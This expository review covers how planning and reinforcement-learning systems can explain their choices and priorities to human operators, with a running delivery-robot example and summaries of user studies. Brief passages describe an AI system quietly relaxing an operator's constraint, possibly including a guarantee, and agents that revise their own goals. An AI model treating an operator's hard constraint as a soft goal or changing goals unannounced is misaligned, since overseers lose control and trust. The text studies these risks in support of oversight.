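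### When the operator names the alternative

Operators often have a particular alternative in mind. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that wraps an existing planner and answers questions about such alternatives. Users can ask why the plan includes or omits an action, why it uses one action instead of another, or why it puts actions in a certain order or at a certain time. The program turns the question into a constraint, has the planner produce a new plan that obeys it, checks that plan against the original model, and shows the user both plans. The user can then add another constraint to the new plan.

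Their warehouse example shows how this can go wrong. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. Tom drives away from a shelf without taking the pallet there, and Jerry fetches it later. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The planner adds that action, and the new plan takes 23.5 time units instead of 20.0, so the original looks better. But in the new plan Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and drives off, and Jerry still fetches it. The extra 3.5 units are the time it takes to pick up a pallet (2) and put it down (1.5).

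The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Tom could deliver the pallet, which is what the user wanted to know. A better answer might be that someone has to scan the destination shelf first, and a robot can't scan while holding a pallet. Cashmore and colleagues suggest checking whether the new plan needs the requested action, and searching further if it doesn't. They suspect no method can guarantee in advance that it will.

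In other problems, the alternative has to be a rule for reacting to whatever the robot finds. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) compares a robot's policy with the path a user expected. In one case, the robot is looking for a hidden target and can also visit a less valuable spot whose position is known. Averaged over all the places where the target might be, the robot's policy finds it about twice as often as the user's path, but almost never visits the known spot. The explanation gives both figures and adds that the target has a much higher weight. It should also state that the figures are averages, because the user's path could still be quicker in a particular run.

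People who have an alternative in mind don't always name it when they ask for an explanation. In *RADAR-X*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery problem before seeing the system's suggestion, which relied on facts the students didn't have. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system hadn't chosen their plan, and the other 20 asked why it had chosen its own plan over all others.

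The first question led to a short explanation of one missing fact, and then a second fact if the student asked for more. The second question led to both facts at once. Students accepted the system's plan 83% of the time when they got the facts one by one, and 42% when they got them together. The 42% can't refer to all 20 students, since eight would be 40% and nine would be 45%. The students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The system's plan was also always the right one given the missing facts, so the study didn't test whether people reject bad plans.

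### Which alternative to show, and how many

An explanation can be accurate and still make the system's choice look better than it is, most simply by comparing that choice with something worse in every respect. Sukkerd and colleagues prevent this by showing only non-dominated alternatives, but a non-dominated alternative can also make the choice look too good. The earlier example of a strict priority order included a route D with 0.19 expected collisions, 45 minutes of travel and 12 private rooms. No other route has fewer expected collisions, so D is non-dominated. Explaining that route A avoids 35 minutes of travel and 11 private rooms compared with D, with 0.01 more expected collisions, would make A look excellent.

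The minimum improvement in step 2 matters here. If it is tiny, the program may show a route that is nearly the same as the chosen one, or one like D. If it is large, the program may skip the alternative that the operator would prefer. Suppose somebody has raised the robot's weight per collision to 30, while the operator still thinks 5 is right, and a third route H exists:

| Route | Minutes | Collisions | Private rooms | Robot's total | Operator's total |
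|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 18 | 13 |
| H | 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 19 | 11.5 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 30 | 15 |

The robot picks A, but the operator would be better off with H. If the program must find a route at least three minutes faster, it shows B. The operator agrees that B is worse than A and approves A. If the route only has to be one minute faster, the program shows H, and the operator can see that A isn't the best plan. A plan that beats the few alternatives shown may still not be the best, because the program may not have shown a better one.

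Sukkerd and colleagues allow improvements smaller than the minimum at a penalty, so the search doesn't have to rule out H completely. They let designers choose the minimum and the penalty, and suggest that the minimum could come from the user's question. An operator who asks "Is there anything two minutes faster?" would then see H.

A sensible default would be to show the runner-up by the system's own total, if it differs noticeably from the chosen plan. In the table, that is H, which loses by only one point. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to alternatives that users ask about. Its tool plans repeatedly to find the best alternative that meets the user's request, judged by duration or number of steps. But a planner that misses H when it searches for a route may well miss it again when it searches for alternatives.

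The number of alternatives should stay small. One per concern is manageable with three concerns but probably not with ten, and 224 conflicts are far too many to read. Even Eifler and Hoffmann's six colleagues, who all knew the method, wanted a clearer display of the answers. But an explanation can also leave out too much. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 people to rate explanations of a robot's route. People rated their understanding higher when they were given a reason for a step, such as that it led to the shortest route. Explaining only the critical steps saved reading time but lowered the ratings. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped people judge the routes.

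A designer can check whether alternatives inform people or merely persuade them by including some that people should reject. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) uses this design to study travel planners that offer something outside the customer's request. Each participant sees six pairs of plans and chooses for a described traveller. In three pairs, the plan outside the request offers a trade-off that should appeal to the traveller, and in the other three it is a decoy. The first plan always meets the request and the second never does, so participants can't spot the decoys by checking which plan meets the request. For the delivery robot, a similar test would show operators routes A and H in some trials and routes A and D in others, and count how often they picked the route that suited their own priorities.

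## Changing the priorities during operation

An explanation may show the operator that somebody set the robot's priorities wrongly. Sometimes the priorities were right when they were set, but the job has since changed. For example, the robot may carry printer paper at nine o'clock, with weights of 1 per minute, 5 per collision and 2 per private room that suit everyone, and then pick up a blood sample at ten. The map is accurate and the planner still finds the route with the lowest total, but that route is too slow for the sample because the weights were suited to printer paper.

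Better weights at the start wouldn't prevent this. Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe a scheduling program for the US Air Force's satellite control network in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012). Often no schedule met every constraint, so users picked the least bad one and then made room for emergency requests. The program's developers, Howe and colleagues, argued that a formula written in advance could hardly capture everything these users considered.

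Changing the weights can also teach operators how a system chooses. An operator who raises the weight per minute in small steps can see the weight at which the robot switches from route A to route B, without calculating it.

### An experiment with five priorities

Clare and colleagues tested whether operators benefit from changing a planner's priorities during a mission. Thirty students and researchers each supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat in a simulation. The vehicles searched for and tracked moving targets, while the participant identified each target and approved every missile launch. An automated planner proposed schedules, which participants could accept, reject or modify.

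One group had a fixed objective function that favoured assigning as many high-priority tasks as possible. A second group could select one of five aims at a time: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. The third group could select any combination of these aims. Each selected aim had a weight of 1.0 and each unselected aim had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless the participant selected it.

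Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the instructions stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes, and neither control could express all of them:

| From minute | Instructions | Closest single aim | Closest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover new ground. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. | New ground | New ground |
| 5 | Search two named areas, then track known targets. Destroy nothing. | Requested searches | Searches and tracking, equally |
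| 10 | Track all targets, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. | Tracking | All three, equally |
| 15 | Destroy all hostile targets. | Destruction | Destruction and tracking, equally |

The last row includes tracking because the armed aircraft could attack only targets that another vehicle was tracking. People limited to one aim at a time had to switch back and forth between aims.

Overall mission performance didn't differ significantly between the groups. With ten people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The fixed-objective group could still steer the planner by creating search tasks or asking it to fit a particular task into the schedule.

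The researchers measured awareness by asking questions about the mission and counting how many unknown targets participants reclassified correctly after receiving new intelligence. People who could combine aims answered the questions better than people limited to one (*p* = 0.013). Their lead over the fixed-objective group narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057), although the researchers later call it significant. Both groups with adjustable priorities reclassified more targets correctly than the fixed-objective group and didn't differ significantly from each other.

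These measures cover what participants knew about the mission. They don't show whether anyone understood the planner better, and some written comments suggest that some participants didn't. One participant who could combine aims wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me in the decision making", and described having to trick the planner into doing things. Participants could see and adjust the five aims, but they couldn't see the planner's other constraints. Some complained that it left vehicles idle for no apparent reason.

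People limited to one aim changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds, while people who could combine aims made 12.4 changes. Four of the ten people in the single-aim group complained in writing about the restriction. The restriction helped when the instructions had only one goal, and this group found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission.

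The only three people who broke the rules were also in this group. They destroyed a hostile target when the instructions forbade it. The planner couldn't have done this alone, because it assigned attacks only when the participant had selected that aim, and the participant also had to approve the launch. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching made errors more likely. That is plausible, but a difference of three people in ten against none in ten could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.21).

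People who could combine aims gave themselves the highest ratings for confidence and performance, although their measured performance was no better. The extra control didn't seem to add much to their work. Self-rated workload and time spent busy were similar in all three groups, and at two points in the changing mission, those who could combine aims answered messages faster than the fixed-objective group.

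The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of being able to change priorities, because the fixed objective also used a different formula. Participants may just have chosen better weights than the designers had, a possibility that Clare and colleagues leave open.

### When operators pursue other aims

Clare and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance. In some versions of the interface, they could change the weights on target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version in which participants could not change the weights.

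Participants said afterwards that they had set their own limits on risk and had considered more than time and target value. They gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control over the objective function. Similarly, if a hospital scored delivery robots only on speed, an operator who steered them away from people's offices would score lower than one who left the weights unchanged.

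With only six participants, the study can't settle much, but it shows why such experiments are hard to interpret. When participants are scored against fixed aims, pursuing any other aim counts as a mistake. In a real mission, an operator's concern about risk might be well founded, or it might conflict with what their commander wants. A log of weight changes, with a reason for each, would help a supervisor tell these cases apart.

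### Ways to state a new priority

The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a NASA research tool that recommends an airport when a flight has to divert, lets operators change the weight it gives each factor. An earlier version of the idea, an aid for pilots, dealt with fires, damage and failed controls, where time and safety mattered most. The newer tool helps ground staff with bad weather and medical emergencies as well, so one set of weights is less likely to suit every case. It shows the weights and the reasons for its recommendation, and operators can ask how other airports rate.

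*Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a NASA chapter, presents three principles behind this design: two-way communication, transparency, and an interface that the operator directs. NASA compared scenarios with and without the whole package of teaming features, so the comparison can't show how much the adjustable weights contributed.

Many operators don't think of their priorities as numerical weights. Clare and colleagues cite research by Hanson and colleagues in which people planning drone routes thought less about numerical optimisation than about their overall goals. Playbook, a system by Miller and colleagues, suits that way of thinking because it groups common tasks into named "plays". The operator picks a play from a list, as a sports coach would.

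The delivery robot could have a play called "Quiet", with the usual weights, and one called "Urgent", in which each minute counts 3. Under "Urgent", route A totals 33 and route B totals 27, so the robot takes B. An operator can pick a play in a second, but can't tell from the name that "Urgent" means accepting two more private rooms. There may also be no play for a package that is both urgent and fragile. Clare and colleagues suspect that plays are too limiting for complex and uncertain missions.

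Each way of stating a priority leaves something out:

| Control | What the robot's operator might enter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders | A minute counts 1.6 | Small changes may have no effect until the route suddenly switches |
| Checkboxes | Speed and privacy | The ticked aims have no order |
| Single choice | Speed | The operator has to keep switching |
| Ranking | Speed, then privacy, then collisions | The amounts behind each rank are missing |
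| Named play | "Urgent" | No play fits, or the name hides a trade-off |
| Plain language | "Hurry, but don't disturb the board meeting" | The system has to guess the amounts |

Clare and colleagues avoided numerical settings because people tend to adjust too little from a starting number. With a slider that starts at 1 per minute, an operator in a hurry might stop at 1.3. The robot would stay on route A, and the operator might conclude that the slider doesn't work. It would help to mark 1.5 on the slider as the point where the route changes.

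Checkboxes avoid that problem but can be confusing in another way. If the planner adds up weighted scores, ticking every box gives the same plans as ticking none, because only the ratios between weights matter. (In the experiment, the zero weight on destroying targets was an exception.)

Clare and colleagues describe a tool in which operators chose and ranked criteria, and a program converted the ranking into weights. In one test, performance was about the same as with a more manual method, but operators needed significantly fewer steps. However, they were not under time pressure.

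With any type of control, operators should see the effect of a change before they commit to it. In the experiment with five aims, the screen showed the current schedule, the planner's proposal and the operator's modified version side by side. The robot could show how the new route is better and worse than the old one, and wait for confirmation. It should also restore the usual weights after the delivery, so that it doesn't take the next load of printer paper through people's offices.

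### From sketches and sentences to weights

Two systems from 2026 estimate the weights from what the operator draws or writes. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes one for drones that search for missing people. The operator can outline an area on a map, build a statement from menus ("Go West of the Field"), mark points to visit or avoid, and choose features that matter, such as trails. The program estimates a weight for each feature and adds up the weighted features to give every place on the map a value.

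A feature's influence fades with distance. If the operator makes trails a priority and enters nothing else, trails start with a weight of 6. A spot on a trail has a value of 6, and a spot one grid square away has 6 × e^−1, or about 2.2. The program then adjusts the weights using the points the operator marks. It assumes that operators mark points correctly 90% of the time, so one misplaced point shouldn't override all their other input.

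The operator sees the result as circles on the map, larger for more valuable places, and can correct an error by adding another point or statement. But the circles don't show why a place has its value. If a trail runs beside a stream and the operator marks a point there, the program can't reliably infer which of the two matters. The circles near that point may look right even if those over other streams are wrong.

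When the operator draws a no-fly area, the program records a high-priority preference for staying outside it. The operator probably means it as a hard constraint, so the flight planner would have to enforce it separately.

Ray and colleagues tested the system with ten public-safety experts in a search scenario covering 39 square kilometres. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from examples of what they do, here the flight paths they drew. The new system matched the experts' priorities at least as well, using about a tenth of the data and computing time. The experts found it easy to use, but a test with ten people and one scenario doesn't show how well it would work for other teams and terrain.

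*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes a system, developed at the telecoms company Ericsson, that manages a mobile network according to written requests. An operator might ask it to maximise total data traffic while giving streaming users at least 7 megabits per second "whenever possible". A language model turns the request into a structured set of objectives and constraints. A second program searches for weights that satisfy them, and a controller uses those weights to decide how to transmit data.

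Plain-language controls can misinterpret a request without the operator noticing. Before special training, the language model filled in the form with the correct structure every time, but got all the content right only 11.3% of the time. After training, the figure was 98%. An operator who saw only that the system had accepted the request couldn't have told whether the form was right. The system should restate the objectives and constraints in plain words, including the numbers, before acting on them.

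Displaying the weights would be less useful, because the system can update them every second. The system can also change the minimum data rate, which matters more to the operator. In the simulation, a language model lowered this minimum when some users' reception was too poor for 7 megabits per second. This raised total traffic by 4.79%, because users with better reception got more of the network's capacity.

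The words "whenever possible" arguably allowed this. But in another test, the request was for "guaranteeing 99.99% reliability", and Demirel and colleagues suggest that the system could relax that target too if reception stayed bad. An operator who asks for a guarantee has set a hard constraint, and needs to know immediately if the system starts treating it as a soft goal.

### Systems that revise their own goals

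Some systems go further and replace the goal itself. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, uses that term for agents that keep reconsidering which goals to pursue. They are meant for situations where designers can't specify the right goal for every event in advance and the operator isn't always available. In the simplest version he describes, the agent:

1. compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect
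2. looks for an explanation of any difference
3. forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one
4. decides which of its goals to pursue now

Aha's group put such an agent on an underwater vehicle, which may be out of contact for weeks. Its task was to survey part of Chesapeake Bay. When it detected engine noise from a simulated vessel, it recorded the noise as unexpected and continued the survey. When it detected sonar pings, it concluded that a hostile vessel was searching for it and retreated to a safe point until the pings stopped, then resumed the survey. The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water, but the scenario was simple, and the agent's designers had written the rule linking pings to retreat.

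Suppose the pings had come from a friendly research ship. An operator who knew only that the vehicle had retreated couldn't have spotted the mistake. The announcement should therefore cover all four steps. For the delivery robot, it might read:

> 10:14. The battery is at 15% instead of the expected 40%, probably because of a faulty cell. The new goal is to return to the post room and charge. The blood sample is still on board, and delivery will resume in about 30 minutes.

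The operator can see that the sample must be collected soon and send someone to get it. They may also know that the battery gauge is unreliable and tell the robot to keep going.

The system should distinguish a new goal from a new plan for the old one. Another of Aha's agents flies drones alongside a human pilot in simulated air combat. After some surprises, the agent first looks for another plan that achieves its current goal, and changes the goal only if it finds none. The pilot may not need to hear about every new flight path, but should be told if the agent is no longer protecting them.

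An agent can also announce a change without asking permission for it. According to Aha, most of these agents follow the operator's commands and consider other goals only when working on their own, within the limits of what the operator intended. He warns that goal reasoning is dangerous without proper constraints, and that researchers still need ways to guarantee them. He also wants agents that can object to a command, for example when they have information that it will fail. Such an agent would have to give its reason at once, while the operator could still respond.

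### Noticing that a plan no longer fits

Operators who are busy with other work may not notice that a plan has gone out of date. Shaikh and Goodrich (2020), in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*, propose a way for a robot to detect this. They describe what the operator wants as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, and score each path on the same scale, where 1 is the best available result for an aim and 0 is the worst.

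Suppose a robot has to move quickly past enemies, and staying hidden matters only a little. The operator's numbers are 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for stealth, and the robot's path has exactly those scores. Then the enemies move away, and the stealth score rises to 0.7. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, falls from 1 to 0.85:

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) / (√(0.9² + 0.1²) × √(0.9² + 0.7²)) ≈ 0.85

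The robot might now look for a new path, even though the current one has only improved.

Their alternative, the intent threshold margin, measures how much the operator would have to lower their demands for the path to meet them. A path is acceptable when its score on every aim *k* is at least *I*ₖ − εₖ, where *I*ₖ is the operator's number for that aim and εₖ is the concession. In the example, no concession is necessary. If the speed score fell to 0.6, the operator would have to concede 0.3.

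The measure treats importance as a minimum score, which is questionable. Someone who says speed is very important doesn't necessarily mean that a path must score at least 0.9.

Shaikh and Goodrich asked people online to rank four paths on each of nine maps, and analysed 47 people's answers. The average rankings closely matched the measure's rankings (a correlation of 0.91). This supports using the measure to compare paths, although cosine similarity gave the same rankings on eight of the nine maps. Because the maps didn't change, the study didn't test whether the measure can detect an outdated plan, which the researchers leave for future work.

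The measure can also mislead when a different route improves. Suppose somebody clears the corridor on the delivery robot's route B, which lowers B's total to 12, below A's 13. If the robot keeps its old scale, A's scores stay the same because A hasn't changed, and the measure doesn't trigger an alarm. If the robot recalculates the scale with A and B as the only routes, A's collision score falls from 1 to 0, but it would fall just as far if B still had 0.19 expected collisions, barely fewer than A's 0.2.

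It may be simpler to keep comparing the current plan with the best alternative. The planner in Clare and colleagues' experiment did this and alerted the participant with a flashing button and a sound when a new schedule was at least 5% better. Under a similar rule, the robot would report the cleared corridor as soon as it reached the map, because B's total is about 8% lower than A's. Neither method would detect the switch from printer paper to a blood sample unless someone told the robot what it was carrying.

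## Showing the priorities of a system that learned its behaviour

So far, the delivery robot has planned with three weights that an operator can read and change. Suppose instead that it learned to deliver packages by trial and error. After each stretch of driving in training, it received a reward, with 1 point subtracted for every minute, 5 for every collision and 2 for every private room it entered. These are the same priorities as before, but the trained robot doesn't look them up. It has learned to predict the total reward each action will bring, and it picks the action with the highest prediction.

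At the post-room door, the robot predicts −13 for route A and −15 for route B. The operator can see that A scores 2 points higher, but not why. The predictions would be the same if A took 13 minutes and B took 15, with no collisions or private rooms on either. The rewards in training were just as ambiguous, since a reward of −7 could mean seven minutes in an empty corridor, or two minutes and a collision.

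### Keeping the types of reward apart

In reward decomposition, the designers split the reward into types before training, and the system learns a separate prediction for each type. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set out the method for an agent that plays a strategy game. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *R*ᶜ is the part of it that belongs to type *c*, then

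*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *R*ᶜ(*s*, *a*), added up over all types *c*.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward the system predicts if it takes action *a* and then follows its policy. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the predictions add up in the same way:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*).

For the robot at the post-room door, this gives:

| | Time | Collisions | Private rooms | Total |
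|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −10 | −1 | −2 | −13 |
| Route B | −6 | −3 | −6 | −15 |
| A minus B | −4 | +2 | +4 | +2 |

The bottom row shows what the robot loses and gains by choosing A over B. A screen would usually show these numbers as bars.

With a dozen types of reward, the operator may want only the smallest set of gains that outweighs the losses. A program can find it by adding up the gains, largest first, until they exceed the total loss. Here the gain on private rooms only equals the loss of 4, so the explanation has to include collisions too. If each private room counted 2.5, that gain would be 5, and "two fewer private rooms" would be enough. The display should still show the loss, or the operator won't know that A takes four minutes longer.

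The robot still chooses by the total, so the bars show numbers that go into its decision. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) find the method appealing because it avoids some concerns about other kinds of explanation. But each prediction has to describe the policy the robot follows. If the prediction for private rooms were based on the robot avoiding them above all else from then on, it would be too optimistic, and the bars would describe a trip the robot won't make.

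Each bar also combines a priority with a forecast. Route B's −3 for collisions could mean 0.6 expected collisions at 5 points each, or 3 at 1 point each. Operators who know that the weight is 5 can divide 3 by 5 to get 0.6 expected collisions, then compare that with the robot's record on that route. The display should therefore show the training weights beside the bars.

The timing of a reward can also matter. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when each type of reward arrives. An operator could then see that the robot will enter a private room in its eighth minute, and check whether a meeting will be under way then.

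### Do the bars help people?

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points, and participants predicted its choice before seeing it. One group then saw only the result. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. A third saw bars for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A fourth saw the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

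Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (*p* = 0.005). The combined scores of the two groups with bars differed significantly from those of the two groups without them (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (*p* = 0.086).

No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions. At three of them, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. At one of these three, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both tried to take everything on the screen into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

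The bars did expose a fault in the agent. During training it sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own side, and its predictions allowed for more of them. The random moves stopped after training, but the predictions still allowed for them, so the bars showed heavy losses from friendly damage even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Only eight participants mentioned it, all of whom had seen the bars.

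A delivery robot that took random turns in training might overestimate collisions in the same way. An operator who saw the long collision bar could conclude that the robot gives safety too much weight and ask to lower it, although the problem is that the robot's collision forecast is too high.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether people can identify an agent's priorities. The analysis covered 127 people who studied simulated cars on a highway and 159 who studied agents playing Pacman. One car received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

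The researchers varied whether participants saw reward bars and which moments they saw. Some participants saw a random sample of moments, and others saw a summary made by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments when the choice of action matters most.

Participants who saw the bars identified the priorities significantly better in both settings. The summaries helped only participants who did not see the bars, and only in Pacman. Adding a summary to the bars made no significant difference overall.

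Participants still had difficulty identifying priorities that were close together. For the car with 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, success rates were 55% with bars and a summary, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% or less without bars. Septon and colleagues see this as a sign that summaries help when priorities are close, but the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap widely (41–69% and 34–54%). One Pacman agent slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills. At most 31% of any group recognised this, which is no better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

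The task also favoured the bars, because participants had to compare types of reward and the bars displayed the agent's predicted value for each. In Pacman, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the same predictions. They couldn't rely on points alone, because the maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent may concentrate on them even though each is worth only 1 point. Neither setting tested whether people could recognise a bad decision.

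Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a video of what happens when the car takes its second-best action and then follows its policy for a few more steps, shown alongside what the car actually did. The first study recruited 147 people and analysed data from 115, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. The second recruited 50 and analysed data from 49, each of whom saw three kinds. The table shows how often participants identified the car's priorities correctly.

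| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the car's behaviour | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and video of the alternative | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have improved their results with it, but the first study did not have this problem and produced almost the same figure.

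These videos may have added more than Septon and colleagues' summaries because they show where the other choice would have led, while a summary shows only what the agent did. In the second study, though, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the video alone first. Their ratings of confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between explanations.

Forcing a single action may not be enough to show the delivery robot taking route B. If the program makes the robot take the first turn towards route B, its policy may send it back to route A at the next corner, and the video will show only a short detour. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a series of actions in such cases.

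### What designers have to do before training

For reward decomposition in this form, the designers must choose the types of reward and build a system that learns a prediction for each, so an operator can't switch it on later. Anderson and colleagues used six neural networks, one per type. Septon and colleagues' agents used one network with shared early layers and a separate output for each type.

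The choice of types limits what operators can learn. If the designers put private rooms and motor noise into one type called "disturbance", the bars can't show how the robot weighs one against the other. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which types they would find meaningful. The operator interviews described earlier would be a good time to ask.

Splitting the reward doesn't necessarily make a system worse. On the highway task, Septon and colleagues found that agents with and without the split earned similar rewards. Some designers split rewards to improve performance. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares two versions of a language model that interprets search queries. The version trained almost entirely on the final search reward scored slightly higher on that reward (0.732 against 0.715), but the version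 with separate rewards for its components produced better-ranked search results. However, scoring the parts of a finished answer doesn't predict how the alternatives would score, so the robot's bars couldn't be drawn from those scores alone.

If the designers trained the system on one combined reward and kept the code for it, a language model may be able to split the reward into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the reward code and a short description of the system, and asks for a version with separate, named components. Engineers could then replay the robot's trips and total each component. They should check that the components add up to the original reward on every trip, and that the names fit, since a component called "safety" might include the penalty for being late.

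This doesn't work when the reward is a learned model with no written terms to separate. For such a model, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) represents each user's weights as *w̄* + δᵤ, where *w̄* is common to all users and δᵤ is that user's departure from it. Researchers can set every δᵤ to zero to see what difference the personal part makes. This could help show whether an answer reflects one person's preferences or the whole group's, but someone still has to work out what the learned weights mean.

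### Conveying the reward function itself

Another approach is to teach operators the reward function, so that they can judge many decisions without an explanation of each. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts the techniques for teaching it into those that describe its features and weights and those that show the resulting behaviour.

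| Technique | What the robot's operator would see |
|---|---|
| Full list | 1 per minute, 5 per collision, 2 per private room |
| Part of the list | Only the most important features |
| Abstraction | Several features combined, such as "disturbance" |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst routes by the robot's reward |
| Behaviour summary | What the robot does at important moments |
| Reward decomposition | Separate predictions for each type of reward |

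A ranking is shorter than the full list of weights, but the order, like the weights themselves, depends on the units. Sanneman and Shah use comparisons of weights to test people's understanding, not as an explanation. Their other tests include asking people to pick the best of several routes and to demonstrate the best route.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested the prediction that lists would work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour in complex ones. People understood reward functions less well, and reported more workload, when there were more features. But direct information about the reward was effective however many features there were. Full or nearly full information was associated with more workload. Abstractions were next best for understanding and were associated with less workload in complex settings.

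A short list of weights seems a sensible default, with related features combined when the list gets long. The operator should be able to expand a combined feature such as "disturbance", because its single weight doesn't show the priorities within it.

People who understand a reward function may still be unable to predict the behaviour it will produce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked practitioners to choose between reward functions. Seeing only the functions, they picked the one that would produce a better policy 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with a person's preferences over behaviour, they chose correctly 93% of the time. If people who work with reward functions need this help, an operator probably needs to see at least some examples of the resulting behaviour beside the reward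 function's weights.

### Choosing informative examples

Some examples reveal much more than others. If a route is both the fastest and the quietest, watching the robot take it shows nothing about how it values time. Suppose the operator already knows the weights for collisions and private rooms, and sees two choices:

- The robot refuses to save four minutes when doing so adds 0.4 collisions and two private rooms. As calculated earlier, this means that a minute counts less than 1.5.
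- In another building, it accepts a route that saves four minutes and adds 0.2 collisions and one private room. The extra penalties total 3, so a minute must count more than 3/4, or 0.75.

We learned from two well-chosen trips that the weight is between 0.75 and 1.5, but we would have learned nothing about it from a hundred trips on which the fastest route was also the quietest.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), the robot uses a model of how people infer objectives from behaviour to select the examples that should tell them most. People don't calculate exact limits on a weight, so Huang, Held and colleagues tried models in which the observer reasons only approximately. Some of these models produced examples that made users better at anticipating what the robot would do in new situations. The paper concludes that better models of how people generalise from examples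 are needed.

How operators interpret the examples also depends on what they already know. Someone who didn't know that the robot tries to avoid private rooms might conclude from the first choice that it gives high priority to avoiding collisions. Examples therefore work best alongside a list of the features.

A robot can also convey its reward function while it works. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes research on an autonomous car that plans its driving to be informative about its reward function. A delivery robot could similarly take a slightly worse route to make its priorities clearer. It should probably do this during training sessions rather than while carrying a blood sample.

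### Policies trained for several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a system to handle many sets of weights, so the user can change the weights without retraining it. An operator might give time and privacy equal weights of 0.5 when delivering printer paper, and raise the weight on time to 0.75 for a blood sample. The user can see the weights, but they don't show how changing them affects what the system does.

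Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find which pieces of behaviour produce the trade-off. For a given set of weights, their method works as follows:

1. It records the trained system in action and cuts the recordings into short segments.
2. It groups similar segments.
3. It trains a copy of the system on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one group.
4. It compares how well the copies do on each objective.

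One test used a simulated running robot that has to balance speed against saving energy. With equal weights, leaving out one group of segments raised the copy's speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. Videos showed that this group consisted of small, slow hops. Leaving out a group with longer strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. (The paper's discussion section reports the result for the hops the wrong way round.)

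For the delivery robot, such an analysis might show that slowing down at doorways adds two minutes to a trip and prevents most collisions. An operator could judge that habit more easily than a pair of weights. But Rajapakse and colleagues haven't tested the explanations on users, and the method needs a new copy for every group of segments. It also explains the copies, which may differ from the original system. In the running example, the full copy's speed score was about 10% below the original's.

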